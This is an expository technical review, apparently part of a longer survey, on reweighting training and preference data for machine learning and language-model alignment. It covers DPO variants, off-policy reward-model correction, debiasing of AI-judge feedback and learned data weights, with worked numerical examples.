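Dropping examples, unlike reweighting them, can remove the points that determine the boundary. Suppose there are majority examples at −2 and −1 and a minority example at +1. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0. Dropping the majority example at −1 balances the classes and moves the boundary to −0.5. Byrd and Lipton saw a similar lasting effect when they removed some of one class's images. The network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not reverse this.

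In Wang and colleagues' CelebA test, cutting every group to the size of the smallest raised worst-group accuracy from 43.1% to 72.1%, with a standard error of 8.6 points. The tuned polynomial loss reached only 53.3% alone and 66.5% combined with Group DRO. On the cats-and-dogs data, however, dropping images gave 58.5% average accuracy, slightly below the 60.5% from unweighted training.

Oversampling can still beat weighting before a network fits every training example, for the reasons given in the first section. An and colleagues trained a small network for five epochs to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account. The area under the ROC curve was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with oversampling. They also showed, on a second toy loss, that a small learning rate does not always remove the difference between the two methods.

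### Retraining only the last layer

In last-layer retraining, developers keep a large network's features fixed and refit only the final linear layer, usually on held-out data. If there are more examples than features, this layer often cannot fit them all, so importance weights still affect the result.

The effect is weaker than the density ratio suggests, though. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the correct weight for two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the minority and majority shares, and let $\delta$ be the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. The minority weight that equalises the two error rates is

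$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

With a 90/10 split, 1,000 examples and 20 features, the weight that equalises the errors is 9.9, close to the usual 9. With 100 features, it is 17. With 200 or more, no finite weight equalises the errors.

Weighting works better than dropping examples in this setting, the reverse of the CelebA result above. Suppose there are 100 features and the two class centres each lie two standard deviations from their midpoint. Stromberg and colleagues' formulas give an error of 5.0% in both classes with the corrected weight, and 9.1% if the developers cut the majority class to 100 examples. Dropping data leaves too few examples to fit the features accurately.

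Real features are not independent, so the researchers replaced the number of features with the number of directions that explain 99% of the variance. This gave only three directions for a CelebA task and two for a CIFAR-10 task. With 20 retraining examples, the corrected weight clearly outperformed the usual one on the worse class in CelebA. With 1,000 examples, the corrected weight was not the best, which they attribute to a small shift between validation and test data or to poor generalisation.

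*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that worst-group accuracy improves drastically when the held-out set used for retraining is better balanced across groups, so part of the success of last-layer retraining may come from its data.

### What carries over to language models?

Language models usually see most of their pretraining text about once. They cannot fit it perfectly, because the same words can have many continuations, so the proportions of different kinds of text should still matter. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of this for languages. They sampled each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature of 2 would give the company's 900 and 100 comparisons shares of 75% and 25%.

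The language models were trained on web text with 2,733 billion tokens (word pieces) of English, 39 billion of Chinese, 1 billion of Swahili and some Italian. The table shows their loss on held-out text; lower is better.

| Sampling | English | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the data (τ = 1) | 2.67 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
| τ = 5 | 2.91 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Nearly equal shares (τ = 100) | 3.02 | 2.76 | 3.01 |
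| τ = 5, then τ = 1 | 2.75 | 2.56 | 2.94 |

Changing the proportions greatly improved results in the rarer languages and made them modestly worse in English. The last row is the paper's own method, which samples rare languages heavily in the first half of training and then returns to the original proportions. These results are losses on held-out text, and the researchers did not test whether the models became more useful in each language.

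Li and colleagues compared sampling with weighting in machine translation. The variance of gradient norms between batches was 0.62 with sampling and 2.25 with weighting, and training converged faster with sampling. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss. But heavy sampling made the model overfit Romanian, which had 600,000 sentence pairs, before it had finished learning French, which had 40 million.

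Examples from rare groups are therefore the most likely to be repeated during training. If Swahili made up a quarter of a 100-billion-token training run, but only 1 billion tokens of Swahili text were available, the model would see each Swahili text about 25 times. It could begin to memorise those texts while still learning from new English ones.

Fine-tuning uses much smaller data sets but is usually brief. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, the effect took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. This suggests that weights still affect the model in ordinary fine-tuning. However, larger models may memorise a small data set in fewer passes, and there is little direct evidence on how quickly weights lose their effect in these models.

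The closest recent experiment, in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), gives easy examples more weight so that a model keeps its general abilities while it learns a new task. One test fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on mathematics and compared weights on whole examples with weights on individual tokens. With token weights, the model kept its general abilities about as well or slightly worse, and it learned much less mathematics. The weights clearly affected the fine-tuned model, but they were not density ratios, and the experiment did not test a correction for skew.

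## How is preference data reweighted when the source of the skew is known?

A preference pair takes shape in three steps. A user writes a prompt $x$, a policy writes two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a judge gives a verdict $v$ on which is better. Training data can differ from the target at any step, so a pair's importance weight is a product of three ratios:

$$w = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{q(y_1,y_2\mid x)}{p(y_1,y_2\mid x)}\cdot\frac{q(v\mid x,y_1,y_2)}{p(v\mid x,y_1,y_2)}.$$

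Developers who know where the skew arose can set the other ratios to 1. In the running example, the language of a prompt reveals the user's group, so the skew is in the first ratio and the weights are 0.556 and 5. If all users wrote in English and the company had no record of their group, the same skew would appear in the third ratio. The longer answer wins 67% of the training comparisons but would win 55% in the target population. Each comparison it won would get a weight of 0.55 / 0.67 ≈ 0.82, and each one it lost would get 0.45 / 0.33 ≈ 1.36. The company would need verdicts from the target population to compute these weights, but only prompts from that population to compute the first ratio.

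Public preference data sets often differ in all three respects. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker model and tested them on other data sets for the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. One reward model, trained on HelpSteer3 with a method designed to improve transfer, was 0.33 percentage points more accurate than the weaker model on HelpSteer3's test pairs but 2.61 points less accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

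### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now train the policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for a reward $r$ has a known form:

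$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss compares their rewards. With $a$ as the preferred response and $b$ as the rejected one, the DPO loss is

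$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}.$$

A small $\beta$ greatly amplifies any skew in the data. Suppose every prompt has one long and one short answer, which the reference policy gives equally often. The company's raw comparisons imply a reward difference of 0.71 in favour of the long answer, and the weighted comparisons imply 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives the long answer 99.9% of the time under the raw comparisons and 88% under the weighted ones.

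### Changed users: IW-DPO

*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang et al., 2025) introduces IW-DPO, which multiplies the DPO loss by the whole ratio $q(x,y_1,y_2,v)/p(x,y_1,y_2,v)$. Developers need a small set of preference pairs, with verdicts, from the target distribution, but they do not have to specify whether the prompts, the responses or the verdicts changed.

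Lodkaew and colleagues reduce each pair to a summary $u$ because a density ratio over whole texts can't be estimated from a small sample. The summary is either the pair's current DPO loss or the two rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that the policy implies for its responses. A standard density-ratio estimator compares the summaries of the training pairs with those of the target pairs, and each training pair gets the weight $q(u)/p(u)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the training and target densities of $u$. The method recomputes the weights during training because the summaries change with the policy. It is based on dynamic importance weighting, whose estimation step adds substantial computation, as Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*.

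The weight $q(u)/p(u)$ equals the average true weight of all training pairs with the same summary $u$. If $u$ is the loss, the weighted average loss is still an unbiased estimate of the current policy's target risk, because pairs with the same summary have the same loss. The weighted gradient can be biased, because two pairs with equal losses can push the policy in opposite directions, yet they get equal weights even if only one of them resembles the target data. When training starts from the reference policy, every loss is log 2 and every implied reward is zero, so the summaries carry no information and all the weights are equal until the policy changes.

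Lodkaew and colleagues tested three scenarios, each with training data that mixed relevant and irrelevant pairs:

| Target | Irrelevant part of the training data |
|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless responses | Helpful but harmful responses |
| Science questions | Science-fiction questions |
| Preferences from Indian culture | Preferences from American culture |

The win rate was about 4% higher overall than with standard DPO. The gain was smaller in the culture scenario, perhaps because the difference there was in the verdicts rather than the texts. Performance fell as the shift became more severe. The choice of density-ratio estimator had little effect.

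In these scenarios, a developer who knew the source of each pair could drop the irrelevant ones. The results therefore suggest that IW-DPO can do some of this filtering without source labels. They are weaker evidence that it can restore the right proportions when every group belongs in the target, as in the running example. Developers with no target sample can instead prepare for a range of possible targets, as Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) do in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*.

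### Changed responses: correcting the reward model

Training a policy also creates a skew, even if users and judges stay the same. A reward model usually learns from the responses of an early policy $\pi_0$, and during reinforcement learning the policy's responses gradually diverge from these. The policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality that people see levels off or falls, a problem known as over-optimisation.

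*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more comparisons from $\pi_0$ would not solve this. With unlimited data, the reward model converges to its best approximation of human preferences on the responses of $\pi_0$, but the developers need the best approximation on the responses of the current policy $\pi$. These approximations differ when no setting of the reward model's parameters matches human preferences exactly, which is the misspecification that Shimodaira studied in 2000.

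Suppose responses are short, medium or long, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model can only add a fixed bonus for each step up in length. The early policy writes the three lengths with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Most of the informative pairs compare a short response with a medium one, so the fitted bonus is +0.35. Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The best bonus for pairs from this later policy is −0.35, but the old reward model still scores longer responses higher.

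The correction is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\pi_0(b\mid x)}.$$

The ratios for prompts and verdicts cancel because the users and judges are the same. These weights need no estimation. In the example, pairs of a medium and a long response get a weight of 4.5, and pairs of a short and a medium response get 0.22. The weighted fit then gives the correct bonus of −0.35 without any new responses or verdicts.

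Overlap holds formally, because a language model gives every possible response some positive probability, but the weights can still leave very little usable data. A pair has two responses, so the second moment of its weight is the square of the second moment for one response. In the example, the second moment is 2.5 for one response and 6.2 for a pair, so 1,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of only 160.

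Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain it after every 100,000 training samples. They also change the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of to $\pi_0$. The table gives win rates against reference responses, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. The third column shows results for ordinary reinforcement learning, and the last shows results for three reward models used in succession.

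| Policy and task | DPO | Reinforcement learning | With corrected reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

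The weights may have contributed little to this gain. To limit their variance, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into 1.014. They also used the relative density ratio, which flattens the weights further, so the reward models trained on almost unweighted data.

A separate comparison, with one random seed, supports the same conclusion. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the KL penalty raised it to 67.5%. Adding one corrected reward model raised it to 68.6%, and adding a second raised it to 71.7%. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, brought no clear improvement. The clearest support for the weights themselves comes from a two-dimensional toy problem in which the researchers did not flatten them. Ordinary training stagnated on this problem, while the corrected method came close to the best policy in three rounds.

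The method also requires the probability that $\pi_0$ assigned to each response in the data. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), an earlier method, avoids this requirement by weighting each pair by $\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi(b\mid x)$ alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that these weights are correct only if $\pi_0$ was equally likely to write any response, which is not true of any useful language model. WPO did better than DPO in three of their six tests and worse in the other three.

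### The same weights inside DPO

DPO suffers from over-optimisation too, although it has no separate reward model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to the way DPO keeps the policy near the reference. For a small margin $m$,

$$-\log\sigma(m) \approx \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}.$$

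The linear term separates the preferred response from the rejected one, and the squared term limits how far the policy moves. If the current policy wrote the responses, the gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as that of a KL penalty. But DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so once the policy has moved away, the squared term no longer restrains it properly. The policy can then shift probability to responses that nobody has judged.

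Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies the DPO loss by the weight from the previous section, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\pi_0$ and a cap $\varepsilon$:

$$w = \min\left\{\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)},\ \varepsilon\right\}, \qquad \frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}.$$

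Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $a_{<t}$ is the text before it. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generated the responses and the cap is removed, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh responses from the current policy.

The cap is necessary because the ratio is a product over tokens. If the policy makes each token just 2% more likely than the reference does, a 200-token response has a ratio of 52, and a pair of such responses has a ratio of about 2,750. In the researchers' tests, the best cap was $\log\varepsilon = 1$, a maximum weight of about 2.7, which gave a win rate of about 92% on summaries. With a much higher cap, a few pairs would dominate training.

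Clipping does nothing about weights that are too small, and these matter more. As training went on, the average ratio fell, so more pairs stopped contributing to the updates. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping and consider it an advantage. With weak regularisation ($\beta = 0.01$), training stopped on its own at a KL divergence of about 30. At that distance, a typical response from the policy is some ten trillion times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so a data set from the reference would almost never contain one. By then the weighted loss can't be a good estimate of the loss on fresh responses, and it helps mainly by ending the training.

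On summaries, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level. Gains on general instructions were modest. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the win rate judged by a GPT-4 model rose from 71.1% with DPO to 74.0%. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, it rose from 5.8% to 6.3%, below the 6.9% of a rival method. Other models had written the responses in the dialogue data, and the researchers fine-tuned their reference policy on the preferred ones, so its probabilities only approximate the true denominator of the importance weights.

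### Changed judges: subtracting the AI's errors

Developers increasingly use AI judges, language models that compare responses, because human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. AI judges have their own biases, such as favouring longer answers, answers that come first and answers from models like themselves. Reweighting their verdicts would require the probability of each human verdict, which training is supposed to discover. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the AI judge's effect on the loss and subtract it.

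Their main method, debiased DPO, needs $N$ pairs with AI verdicts $\hat v$ and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with human verdicts $v$. The AI judge labels the smaller set as well. The loss is

$$L = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_{\text{DPO}}(\hat v_j) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\hat v_i) - \ell_{\text{DPO}}(v_i)\big], \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_A(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_A(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_H(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_H(y_2\mid x)}.$$

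The second sum is called a residual correction. The responses in the AI-labelled and human-labelled pairs may come from different policies, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$ respectively. The density ratio $w_i$ adjusts for this difference, so the correction measures the AI judge's errors on the kinds of response in the large AI-labelled set.

Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 75% of the large set. Compared with humans, it chooses the longer answer 20 points too often when the difference in length is big and 5 points too often when it is small. Pairs with a big difference make up 80% of the large set but only half of the human-labelled set. The unweighted residual, averaged over the human-labelled set, is 12.5 points, so the corrected share is 62.5%. Weighting the big-difference pairs by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and the small-difference pairs by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 raises the residual to 17 points and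 gives the true share, 58%.

This estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it is consistent (it converges to the right answer as the data grow) if either the weights or the AI judge is correct. A perfect judge makes every residual zero, so errors in the weights have no effect, while correct weights allow the subtraction to work however biased the judge is. In the example, when both are wrong, an error of 4.5 points remains no matter how much data is added.

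Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had already used this idea in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, without separate AI and human data sets. They estimate the probability that people prefer the responses of a policy $\pi$ to those of the reference policy. Their estimator adds weighted residuals to the predictions of a preference model $\hat g$:

$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_k)\big] + \frac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)\big[v - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big],$$

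averaged over the data. Here $v$ is 1 if the judge preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an estimate of the policy that wrote the responses. The bias that remains is proportional to the error in $\hat g$ times the error in $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it disappears if either is zero.

Xu and colleagues tested this on generated film reviews, where they knew the true probability was 0.681. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its output with random numbers, and the reference policy wrong by using a model without fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error was small with a moderately large sample as long as either the preference model or the reference policy was right. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and hardly fell beyond 800 samples.

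Xia and colleagues' error bound for debiased DPO multiplies the error in the weights by the square root of the rate at which the AI and human judges disagree. A poor AI judge therefore gives weak protection against wrong weights. At a disagreement rate of 40%, their effect falls by only about a third, compared with four-fifths at a rate of 4%. The bound also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. A second method in the paper, debiased identity preference optimisation, drops that assumption but must generate new responses during training.

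When the two judges disagree on a pair, the correction is linear in the margin and has no minimum. A large network that could fit each pair separately would therefore lower the loss without limit by pushing these margins further towards the human verdicts. The theory excludes this by assuming bounded probabilities. In practice, debiased DPO probably depends on short training or regularisation, as ordinary weighting does.

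To test the method, the researchers flipped 40% of the verdicts at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the true verdict for 20% of the pairs. They compared debiased DPO with DPO on the resulting mixture and with DPO on only correct verdicts. The table shows the win rates. For the last two tasks, these are from the lower of two sampling temperatures.

| Task | DPO, mixed verdicts | Debiased DPO | DPO, all verdicts correct |
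|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Debiased DPO recovered most of the loss, but the test was favourable. Random flips make preferences look weaker without favouring any kind of answer, unlike a bias towards length. The pairs with restored verdicts were also a random sample of the whole set, so the correct density ratio was 1 and the experiment did not test the weights. A more realistic test used a small language model as the AI judge and a larger one in place of humans. The two models agreed on 62% of the pairs. Debiased DPO raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model judged every pair.

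Neither comparison includes DPO trained only on the pairs with correct verdicts, so it is unclear how much the AI verdicts contributed, and they could even have made the results worse. Suppose, as a simpler case, that a company only wanted to estimate a share near 50%. Each human verdict would have a variance of about 0.25, while the difference between the human verdict and an AI verdict with 40% random errors would have a variance of about 0.40. Using the human verdicts alone would then be more precise than using them to correct the AI's. For this task, an AI judge is worth including only if it disagrees with people less than about a quarter of the time.

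### What developers must know

The methods differ most in the information they require.

| What differs from the target | Method | Weight on a pair | What developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, with their group on record | Group weights | $q(g)/p(g)$ | Each pair's group and the target shares |
| Prompts, responses or verdicts | IW-DPO | $q(u)/p(u)$ | A small target sample with verdicts |
| Responses | Corrected reward model | $\dfrac{\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\pi_0(b\mid x)}$, flattened | Probabilities under the original policy |
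| Responses | IS-DPO | The same ratio with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for $\pi_0$, capped | Responses written by the reference policy |
| Judge | Debiased DPO | $\dfrac{\pi_A(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_A(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_H(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_H(y_2\mid x)}$, on the residual only | Human and AI verdicts on the same pairs, and probabilities under both policies |

A company that collects its own comparisons can save the original policy and compute its probabilities later. With public data this is often impossible, because the responses may come from several models that the company cannot run. Xu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a language model on the responses and using its probabilities instead. The ratio is then only an estimate, and small errors in each token's probability multiply over a long response.

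Corrections for different skews can be combined by multiplying their weights, but the reductions in effective sample size multiply too. Correcting for language leaves the company with an effective sample size of 360 out of 1,000, and correcting for the policy's drift in the example above leaves 160. If the two skews are unrelated, correcting for both leaves 58.

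## Can weights for preference data be learned from the data?

Developers often suspect that their preference data are skewed but don't know how. Three recent methods estimate weights without requiring developers to identify the source of the skew. They rely on records of what users click and copy, on a reward model's uncertainty, or on how each training example affects the loss on a small trusted set.

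### Clicks and copies

Chatbot users rarely rate answers, but they often copy the useful ones, and companies can log this at almost no cost. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for learning from such logs. Six of the ten authors work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, which supplied the computing power.

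For a prompt and response $x$, let $Y^* = 1$ if the user is satisfied and $T = 1$ if the user would copy a satisfactory answer. The log shows a copy only when both equal 1, so the observed feedback is $Y = Y^* T$. The two variables define four groups, and the log identifies only the group where both equal 1. In the table, users are satisfied with 60% of long answers and 60% of short ones. They would copy half of the satisfactory long answers but only a tenth of the satisfactory short ones, which they can simply read.

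| Group | Satisfied | Would copy a good answer | Copy in the log | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | yes | yes | yes | 30% | 6% |
| Negative-active | no | yes | no | 20% | 4% |
| Positive-passive | yes | no | no | 30% | 54% |
| Negative-passive | no | no | no | 20% | 36% |

If developers treated every missing copy as a bad verdict, the reward model would learn that long answers are satisfactory five times as often as short ones. ImplicitRM instead trains two estimators, $r(x)$ for the probability of satisfaction and $t(x)$ for the propensity to copy. Each uncopied answer then counts partly as a good one, with the weight

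$$P(Y^*=1 \mid Y=0, x) = \frac{r(x)\,(1-t(x))}{1-r(x)\,t(x)},$$

and the rest of its weight counts as a bad one. With the correct $r$ and $t$, the weight is 0.43 for long answers and 0.57 for short ones, and adding the copied answers gives 60% for both lengths. Training alternates between recomputing these weights and updating the two estimators. Inverse-probability weights would instead multiply each copied short answer by 10, whereas ImplicitRM's weights never exceed 1.

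The propensity depends only on the text of the prompt and response, so it can reflect that people copy factual answers more often than small talk, but not differences between users that don't show in the text. If programmers copy more than other people and also have different tastes, their tastes will count for too much.

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss computed from true preferences. The proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities are exactly right. The underlying model also assumes that, given the text, satisfaction is independent of the propensity to copy, and that nobody copies an answer they dislike.

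The assumption about group probabilities is very strong, because calculating them requires $r(x)$, which the reward model is supposed to learn. Only the product $r(x)\,t(x)$ can be estimated from the log. Copy rates of 30% and 6% fit the table, but they fit equally well if users copy half of all good answers and are satisfied with 60% of long answers and 12% of short ones. More data of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right. The objective also stays the same if the two estimators swap roles, so telling them apart requires another assumption, such as a restriction on how propensity can vary with the text.

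The experiments simulated copies in three data sets with explicit ratings. On UltraFeedback, the reward model explained 52% of the variance in true preferences, compared with 15% for the simple approach of counting missing copies as bad verdicts and 48% for the best rival method. A language model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards gave safe responses to 93% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test, compared with 84% for the simple approach and 91% for the best rival.

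However, the simulation hid copies of good responses at random, so every good response was equally likely to have a recorded copy. The results therefore support how ImplicitRM treats missing copies, but they do not show whether it can correct for differences in propensity, such as the one between the long and short answers above.

### Uncertainty, then validation data

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, estimate which examples are informative and which are probably mislabelled. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, run each example through a reward model several times with dropout on, so that its predictions vary. Let $u_i$ be the variance of the predicted ratings for example $i$, and let $q_i$ be the gap between the average prediction and the human rating, divided by the range of the predictions. The initial weight is

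$$w_i^0 = e^{\,u_i - \gamma q_i},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the penalty for disagreement. The idea is that an uncertain model can learn a lot from an example, while a confident model that disagrees with a label may have found an error. In a check on HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, ambiguous examples had an average $u$ of 0.23 and $q$ of 0.34. Examples with artificial noise had 0.14 and 0.62. With $\gamma = 1$, a typical ambiguous example would get 1.4 times the weight of a typical noisy one.

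But a minority preference can look just like a labelling error. Suppose the company's reward model ignores language and predicts that the longer answer wins 67% of the time. Its disagreement with a verdict is 0.33 if the verdict favours the longer answer and 0.67 if it favours the shorter one. With the same uncertainty everywhere, a range of 1 and $\gamma = 1$, the initial weights are 0.72 and 0.51. The weighted share for the longer answer rises to 74%, even further from the correct 55%.

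DORM's second stage can undo such mistakes by using validation data. It solves a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

$$\min_w\ L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big) + \beta \sum_i (w_i - w_i^0)^2, \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The inner problem is to train the reward model's parameters $\theta$ on the weighted data. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the validation loss without moving them far from their initial values. To avoid expensive second derivatives, Zhang and colleagues train two copies of the model, one on only the weighted training data and the other on the validation data too. An example's weight rises when the copy trained with validation data fits the example better than the other copy does, though the weight is also pulled towards its initial value.

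Most of the improvement came from the validation stage. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, standard training scored 85.3%, the initial weights alone 86.4%, the validation stage alone 89.1%, and both together 90.2%. Standard training also had access to the 3,500 validation examples, so the gain did not come just from more data.

To save computation, DORM used one weight for each of its five data sets instead of one for each example. The experiments therefore show that it can choose a good mixture of sources, but not that it can find bad labels within a source. During training, the weight of HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while the weight of OffsetBias, which is meant to reduce the biases of AI judges, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that OffsetBias is noisy or unreliable. It may instead have dropped because training on OffsetBias did little to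 reduce the loss on the other four data sets, which supplied most of the validation examples.

### Differentiating through training

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that learns a weight for every example. All seven authors work at Hiddenweights or Arena, and three also have university posts. Hiddenweights builds systems to automate the design of training data and reward signals, and Arena supplied the preference data, so both companies have an interest in the result.

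The method needs a small trusted set from the target domain. Let $\mathcal{A}(w,\theta_0,T)$ be the model that results from $T$ training steps on the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$, starting from parameters $\theta_0$. The learned weights, which the paper calls dataweights, approximately solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ L'\big(\mathcal{A}(w,\theta_0,T)\big),$$

where $L'$ is the average loss on the trusted set. DORM's objective refers to the model that minimises the weighted loss, and in a network large enough to fit every example the weights may hardly affect that model. Here the objective refers to the model after a fixed number of steps, when the weights still matter.

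The method improves the weights by gradient descent, using the metagradient, which is the derivative of $L'$ with respect to $w$. For a single training step with learning rate $\eta$, it is easy to write down:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_0), \qquad \frac{\partial L'(\theta_1)}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, \nabla L'(\theta_1)^\top \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_0).$$

An example gains weight if its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the trusted loss. But a single step poorly predicts the effect over a whole training run, because each update changes the effect of later ones. Driss and colleagues therefore differentiate through longer segments, typically 5–10% of the run, and update the example weights after each segment. They found that very short segments made the results much worse.

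Dataweights are not density ratios. Suppose the company has a trusted set in which the longer answer wins 55% of comparisons, and its reward model has only a single bonus for length. The metagradient raises the weight of every comparison that the shorter answer won, including those from English-language users, because each such comparison lowers the bonus. The average win rate for longer answers then matches the trusted set, but the weights do not restore the correct balance between the two groups.

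The main test used 155,577 comparisons from Arena's users to train a reward model built on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The target was STEM questions, with verdicts from qualified annotators or checks of mathematical correctness. One set of 6,796 pairs was used to learn the weights and another of the same size to test the model. The rival methods estimated each training example's influence on the target loss and kept only the highest-scoring examples.

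Dataweighting reached a test loss of 0.578, against 0.619 for TRAK, the best selection method. Dataweighting's loss was 15% lower than that of unweighted training, which implies an unweighted loss of about 0.68. Guessing would give a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing useful about the STEM pairs. Dataweighting raised the geometric mean probability given to the correct verdict from 51% to 56%, so the resulting model was still weak despite the large relative improvement in loss.

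Keeping only a small share of the data also created a new skew, toward shorter answers. The shorter answer was preferred in 40% of comparisons in the full data, but in 81% of the top 10% chosen by TracIn, a rival method, and the test loss rose to 1.74. Driss and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to use length as a shortcut, though they did not test this directly. They examined response lengths only for the selection methods, not for their own weights.

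Learned weights also helped when human and AI verdicts were combined. Verdicts from Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with those of Arena users 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 Gemini verdicts to 45,000 human ones gave no improvement over the human verdicts alone when the data was unweighted, but the weighted mixture did better than either source.

### Weights from an embedding

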